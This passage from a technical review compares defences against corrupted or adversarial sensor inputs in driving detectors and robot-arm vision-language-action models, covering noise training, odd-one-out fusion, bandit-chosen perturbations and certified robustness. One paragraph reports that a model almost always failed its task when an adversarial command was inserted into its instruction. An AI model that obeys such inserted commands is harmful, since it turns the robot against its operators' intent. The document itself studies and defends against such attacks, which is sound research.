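Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, $y$ the correct answer and $\epsilon_i$ the noise. Training alternates between clean data and this worst single fault. A version that needs less computation skips the maximum and corrupts the sensors in turn. The experiments compared both methods with training that adds noise to every sensor at once. They used AVOD, a car detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data, on the KITTI driving dataset.

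They report the lower of the two single-sensor scores and the gap between them, which is enough to reconstruct all four conditions. The table gives average precision on the easiest cars for a model whose fusion layer averages the two sensors' features.

| Noise in training | No noise | Less harmful single noise | More harmful single noise | Both | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.4 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 28.1 | 45.1 |
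| both sensors at once | 76.0 | 76.0 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| one sensor, the worse of the two | 76.3 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| one sensor, in turn | 77.5 | 77.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.4 |

The detector trained without noise scores 17 points below the additive baseline, so the two kinds of noise compound strongly. Training on one noisy sensor at a time removes nearly all of this extra loss, and it protects the detector against noise on both sensors better than training with noise on both does. For cars of moderate difficulty, the detector trained on the worse single noise still scores 5 points below the additive baseline, while the one trained on each sensor in turn matches it.

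This result is good evidence against any general rule that single-sensor robustness fails to carry over. Kim and Ghosh treat it as an exception, because in most of their other comparisons the detector trained on noise in both sensors did best against such noise. They suspect that averaging corrupted features held that detector back here. The noise is also random, so the two corrupted inputs never support the same false picture. A detector that has learned to handle noise in each sensor may handle noise in both at once but still fail when two false inputs agree.

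### The odd one out

Yang and colleagues built a defence that depends on disagreement. Their model has $k$ inputs, each with its own feature extractor, and an extra "odd-one-out" network compares the features. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities $o_i$, one for each input being the corrupted one and a last one for no corruption. The model also has $k+1$ small fusion networks. Network $e_i$ combines every input except input $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The output is their weighted sum:

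$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i$$

If the odd-one-out network gives a high probability that the camera input is corrupted, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion network that leaves out the camera. Yang and colleagues trained these parts on clean data and on attacks against one input at a time, and left the feature extractors unchanged. They tested the model on KITTI with three inputs: a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map calculated from a stereo pair. The attacker knew the whole defence. The scores below are average precision for cars.

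| Fusion | No attack | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, features joined together | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| adaptive weights, trained on single attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| odd one out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

With standard fusion, one corrupted input outweighs two clean ones. The odd-one-out model comes close to detectors that leave out the attacked input, which score between 90.4 and 93.2. The defence works better when the inputs have more in common. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network was right in 93% to 98% of cases. On kitchen videos, where images, motion and sound have less in common, it was right in 67% to 89%.

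If an attacker falsifies two of the three inputs, the odd-one-out network has no output to represent that case. Each of the four fusion networks includes at least one false input, so no choice of weights can exclude both. If the camera image and the stereo depth map are both falsified to show an empty road, LiDAR becomes the odd one out, and the model discards the only uncorrupted input. The discarding rule for three sensors failed in the same way.

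On a real car, a single attack on the cameras could falsify two of the three inputs, because the stereo depth map is computed from camera images. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by altering each input separately in software. They leave attacks on several inputs to future work, which would have to scale up the method. With three inputs, adding an output for each pair wouldn't be enough, because two false inputs that agree can't be distinguished from two correct ones.

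### Too many combinations to list

An attacker facing $n$ sensors could corrupt any of $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, including $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five sensors give 31 subsets, and uncorrupted sensors outnumber corrupted ones in only 15 of these cases (the 5 single sensors and the 10 pairs). Varying the strength and timing of each attack multiplies the number of cases.

Sensor dropout blanks each sensor at random during training, independently of the others, so the designer does not have to list every combination of corrupted sensors. If each of five sensors has a 20% chance of going blank, one sensor is missing in 41% of training examples, two in 20% and three or more in 6%. With enough examples, the policy trains on every combination, although any particular pair is missing alone in only 2% of them. A blank sensor is easy to recognize, but a false one may not be. A policy that works with missing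 sensors may still rely on false ones, like the robot-arm models that did worse with an outdated camera view than with none.

Joint adversarial training lets a simulated attacker change all the sensors at once, each within its own limit. Since the attacker may also leave any sensor alone, a policy that withstood the worst joint attack would withstand every attack on a subset, and designers would not need to list the subsets. But the search for the worst attack is approximate. If it corrupts every sensor each time, the policy never learns to rely on one working sensor when the others are corrupted, which may be part of why training on noise in both sensors did so poorly in the AVOD table. Yang and colleagues object that adversarial training of a whole network takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on clean data. In the vehicle experiments, joint training undid only part of the harm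 from single-sensor training.

### Searching for the most harmful perturbation

A third approach is to train on whatever currently hurts the policy most. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for robot-arm models. The paper tested 17 perturbations in four categories, which it calls modalities: five errors in the arm's movements, six changes to the camera images, three to the environment and three to the instruction.

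They first tested whether visual robustness carries over to other kinds of perturbation. BYOVLA, an existing method that finds the image regions a model is most sensitive to and repaints the irrelevant ones, raised success under image perturbations by 4.0 points on average but did not raise it under non-visual perturbations. This is limited evidence that visual robustness doesn't carry over, because a method that only edits the image has no obvious way to correct a noisy motor.

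Guo and colleagues' ablations are a better test because they involve retraining the policy itself. Training π0 only against errors in its movements left its average success under the six image perturbations almost unchanged, at 62.0% compared with 62.6%, but results for individual perturbations changed much more. Success rose from 20.8% to 40.8% with dead pixels, but fell from 73.3% to 64.1% with a rotated image and from 74.6% to 63.2% with a shifted image. Training only on input perturbations raised average success under movement errors from 44.5% to 48.5%. Robustness therefore carries over unevenly between categories, and training against one category can make the policy less robust to some perturbations in another.

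The full method trains against both. For movements, it computes the small error that most increases the training loss. For inputs, it treats the choice of perturbation as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. At training step $n$ it picks the perturbation $i$ with the largest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_i}}$$

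where $r_i$ is how much the perturbation has lately increased the loss, $N_i$ is how often the method has picked it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration. For example, with $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$, a perturbation with $r = 1.0$ that the method has tried 50 times scores 1.30. One with $r = 0.5$ and only 5 tries scores 1.46, so the method tries that one next, in case it is worse than it has seemed.

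Average success over the 17 perturbations rose from 62.6% for π0 to 76.6%. Without the bandit it was 69.3%, and π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations reached only 61.8%. The choice of training perturbations evidently matters a lot, even when they come from the same list.

But the bandit chooses one perturbation from the list at a time, so it can't detect when two mild perturbations are dangerous together. A designer could add pairs to the list. The 11 perturbations that affect the model's inputs would give 55 pairs, which is manageable, though the number grows quickly for larger groups. Training already includes one kind of combination, because the method adds a small worst-case change to the pixels on top of the perturbation the bandit picked. When the bandit picks a reworded instruction, the policy receives an altered image and an altered instruction together.

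For a mixed test, Guo and colleagues drew one input perturbation and one output perturbation at random. RobustVLA's success rate was 14.5 points higher than π0's and 10.4 points higher than BYOVLA's. These gains are close to the 14.0 and 12.6 points for single perturbations, so training still helps against the mixture. They don't show whether the mixture does more harm than its parts. The test also doesn't cover two corrupted sensors, because one of the two perturbations always affects the arm's movements or pushes the robot.

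### Training on single perturbations and testing on pairs

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment missing from the drone studies, which would train a policy on two perturbations separately and then test it on both at once. Its model first trains on corrupted instructions and then on corrupted images, with the severity increasing in steps. A second stage briefly uses clean data to recover the model's precision. The paper separates the stages because training on clean data teaches the model to use fine detail, while training on corrupted data teaches it to ignore that detail. The model never trains on a corrupted instruction and a corrupted image together.

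Xie and colleagues then tested four such combinations. The table shows one of them, which pairs gibberish at the end of the instruction with distorted colours in the image. The model had been trained on both, but only separately.

| Model | No perturbation | Gibberish | Distorted colours | Both | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, before training | 70.25% | 25.75% | 66.50% | 12.00% | 22.00% |
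| OpenVLA, after | 69.25% | 65.25% | 68.25% | 61.25% | 64.25% |
| π0, before | 89.75% | 39.00% | 91.50% | 41.25% | 40.75% |
| π0, after | 92.50% | 88.75% | 90.75% | 90.00% | 87.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, before | 96.50% | 93.00% | 94.50% | 95.25% | 91.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, after | 95.75% | 96.50% | 95.75% | 97.00% | 96.50% |

Before the training, the two perturbations compound for OpenVLA, which falls 10 points below the additive baseline. The rates are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests 400 trials per condition. With that many trials, the margin of error for the gap would be about 8 points. After the training, the gap is 3 points, well within the margin. When the image perturbation is a blocked patch instead, the trained OpenVLA and π0 fall 3 and 4 points below the baseline, also within the margin, and OpenVLA-OFT is slightly above it.

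Single-perturbation training carried over to the pair here, as it did for the AVOD detector. One result suggests caution in comparing the joint and single tests. Before training, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in under 2% of trials when an adversarial command was inserted in its instruction, wherever the command was placed. When the image's colours were also distorted, it succeeded in 24%. Perhaps the distortion makes the model less likely to follow the false command, but the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

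Training also seems to protect mainly against the perturbations it includes. On OpenVLA, RobustVLA succeeds in 60.9% of trials with strong random noise in the image, compared with 1.0% for STRONG-VLA. With distorted colours, RobustVLA succeeds in 38.1% and STRONG-VLA in 69.3%. Under image perturbations left out of the first stage of training, STRONG-VLA averaged 68.63%, compared with 68.56% for the model without this training. An attacker free to choose the perturbation would pick one that training missed, which could involve just one sensor.

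### Certificates for several inputs

A certificate is a proof that a model is robust to every perturbation up to a stated limit, whereas tests cover only the perturbations that somebody thought to try. *MMCert* (2024) claims the first certified defence for models with several input modalities. The defence runs the model on many random sub-samples of the input, each containing a small part of every modality, and combines the predictions.

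A guarantee for this kind of vote follows from a short counting argument. Suppose a car divides its camera image into 100 patches and its LiDAR scan into another 100, and each sub-sample contains 5 patches of each. An attacker can change up to $r_1$ image patches and $r_2$ LiDAR patches in any way. A sub-sample that happens to contain no changed patch gives the same prediction as before, so the attacker can only affect the others. Their share is

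$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{100-r_1}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} \cdot \frac{\binom{100-r_2}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ patches from $n$. At worst, every affected sub-sample switches from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2q$. The result is therefore certain to stay the same if the winner's lead exceeds $2q$.

With two changed image patches and an honest LiDAR scan, $q$ is 9.8%, so the winner needs a lead of 19.6 points. Two changed LiDAR patches alone require the same. If the attacker changes two of each, $q$ is 18.6% and the required lead is 37.3 points. Say that 65% of sub-samples vote for "obstacle" and 35% for "clear road", a lead of 30 points. The car then has a certificate against either attack alone but none against both. (This doesn't mean that the joint attack would succeed, only that the argument can't exclude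 it.)

| Lead needed, in points | 0 LiDAR patches | 2 LiDAR patches | 4 LiDAR patches | 8 LiDAR patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 image patches | 0 | 19.6 | 37.6 | 69.4 |
| 2 image patches | 19.6 | 37.3 | 53.5 | 82.2 |
| 4 image patches | 37.6 | 53.5 | 68.2 | 93.9 |
| 8 image patches | 69.4 | 82.2 | 93.9 | impossible |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right and its lead in the vote is large enough to guarantee the prediction. It never rises as one moves right or down in the table. With eight patches of each kind, even a unanimous vote carries no guarantee, although a strong majority would still be enough against eight patches of one kind. As in the multiplicative baseline, the share of sub-samples unaffected by both attacks is the product of the shares unaffected by each, so together the attacks use up slightly less of the lead than the sum of what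 each uses alone.

Smaller sub-samples are less likely to contain a changed patch, but they also give the model less information, which reduces the lead in the vote. This example has roughly 5.7 quadrillion possible sub-samples, too many to run the model on. One has to estimate the vote from a random selection instead, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

*MMCert* reports tests of its defence on two tasks, finding the road in driving scenes and recognizing emotions. The defence significantly outperformed randomized ablation, a leading certified defence for a single modality that the researchers extended to several. A plausible reason is that randomized ablation samples from one pool containing the parts of every input, which doesn't suit inputs of very different sizes. If an image has 10,000 parts and a sound recording has 100, a random 1% of the pool contains about one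 part of the recording, and often none.

Limits on how many parts the attacker can change also exclude some simple attacks. Turning the camera by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, far more than any such limit allows. A certificate for this attack has to cover rotations up to a maximum angle.

### Why two certificates don't make a joint one

A certificate for the camera covers every image within its limit only if the LiDAR data is uncorrupted, and a certificate for LiDAR likewise assumes an uncorrupted image. Neither certificate covers an input in which both are corrupted. For example, a car that brakes according to the smaller of two distance readings would be certified never to miss an obstacle when only one reading is false, whatever its value, but would have no such guarantee when both are false.

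The margins behind each certificate can be combined. In the patch example, each attack alone reduces the lead by at most 19.6 points, so a lead above 39.2 points is enough to withstand both. A published certificate that gives only the limit omits the spare lead, which a joint guarantee would need.

Certificates for individual sensors can be combined when a separate network processes each sensor's data, as in late fusion. The camera detector receives no LiDAR data, so its certificate holds even if the LiDAR data is corrupted, and the same is true in reverse. If the car stops for an obstacle that either detector finds, one valid certificate is enough to guarantee the stop. This is a reason to use late fusion apart from its accuracy, but it requires certificates for the individual detectors, and the rule also makes the car stop for false obstacles.

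### From one frame to a whole flight

Road detection and emotion recognition end with a single prediction, but a policy's actions change what its sensors measure next. A guarantee for each frame therefore doesn't automatically extend to the whole flight.

Certificates for individual frames can guarantee the whole path if the policy chooses from a short list of actions and every frame it receives is certified, meaning that the attack can't change the chosen action. The first action is then the same as without an attack, so the vehicle reaches the same place and receives the same next frame, and this repeats for the rest of the path. The guarantee requires every frame to be certified. A one-minute flight at ten frames per second has 600 frames, and if 99% of frames are certified and the uncertified ones occur at random, the chance that all 600 are certified is about 0.2%. After one wrong action,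 the vehicle may be off the original path, where the certificates for the original frames no longer apply.

Most policies issue continuous commands, for which a certificate can only guarantee that the error stays small. Suppose a drone's commanded speed is never wrong by more than 0.1 m/s. If the policy holds a set velocity and never corrects its position, the drone can drift 6 m off its route in a minute, beyond the 5 m limit in the ARMOR tests. If the policy removes 10% of the drone's deviation from its route at every frame, the same error never moves it more than 0.1 m. The certificate for each frame is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how the policy and the vehicle respond over time.

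The guarantee weakens further when a model also takes past readings as input. ARMOR's encoder reads the last 200 time steps, so a single false reading stays in its input for 200 steps. An attacker who can change two patches in each frame can change 400 over that history, which a certificate for two patches doesn't cover.

A guarantee for the flight has to cover every state the attacker could push the vehicle into by simultaneously falsifying every sensor they can access. Control theory's results on reachable states don't cover a policy that works from camera images, because the proof would also have to account for what the camera would show in each of those states.
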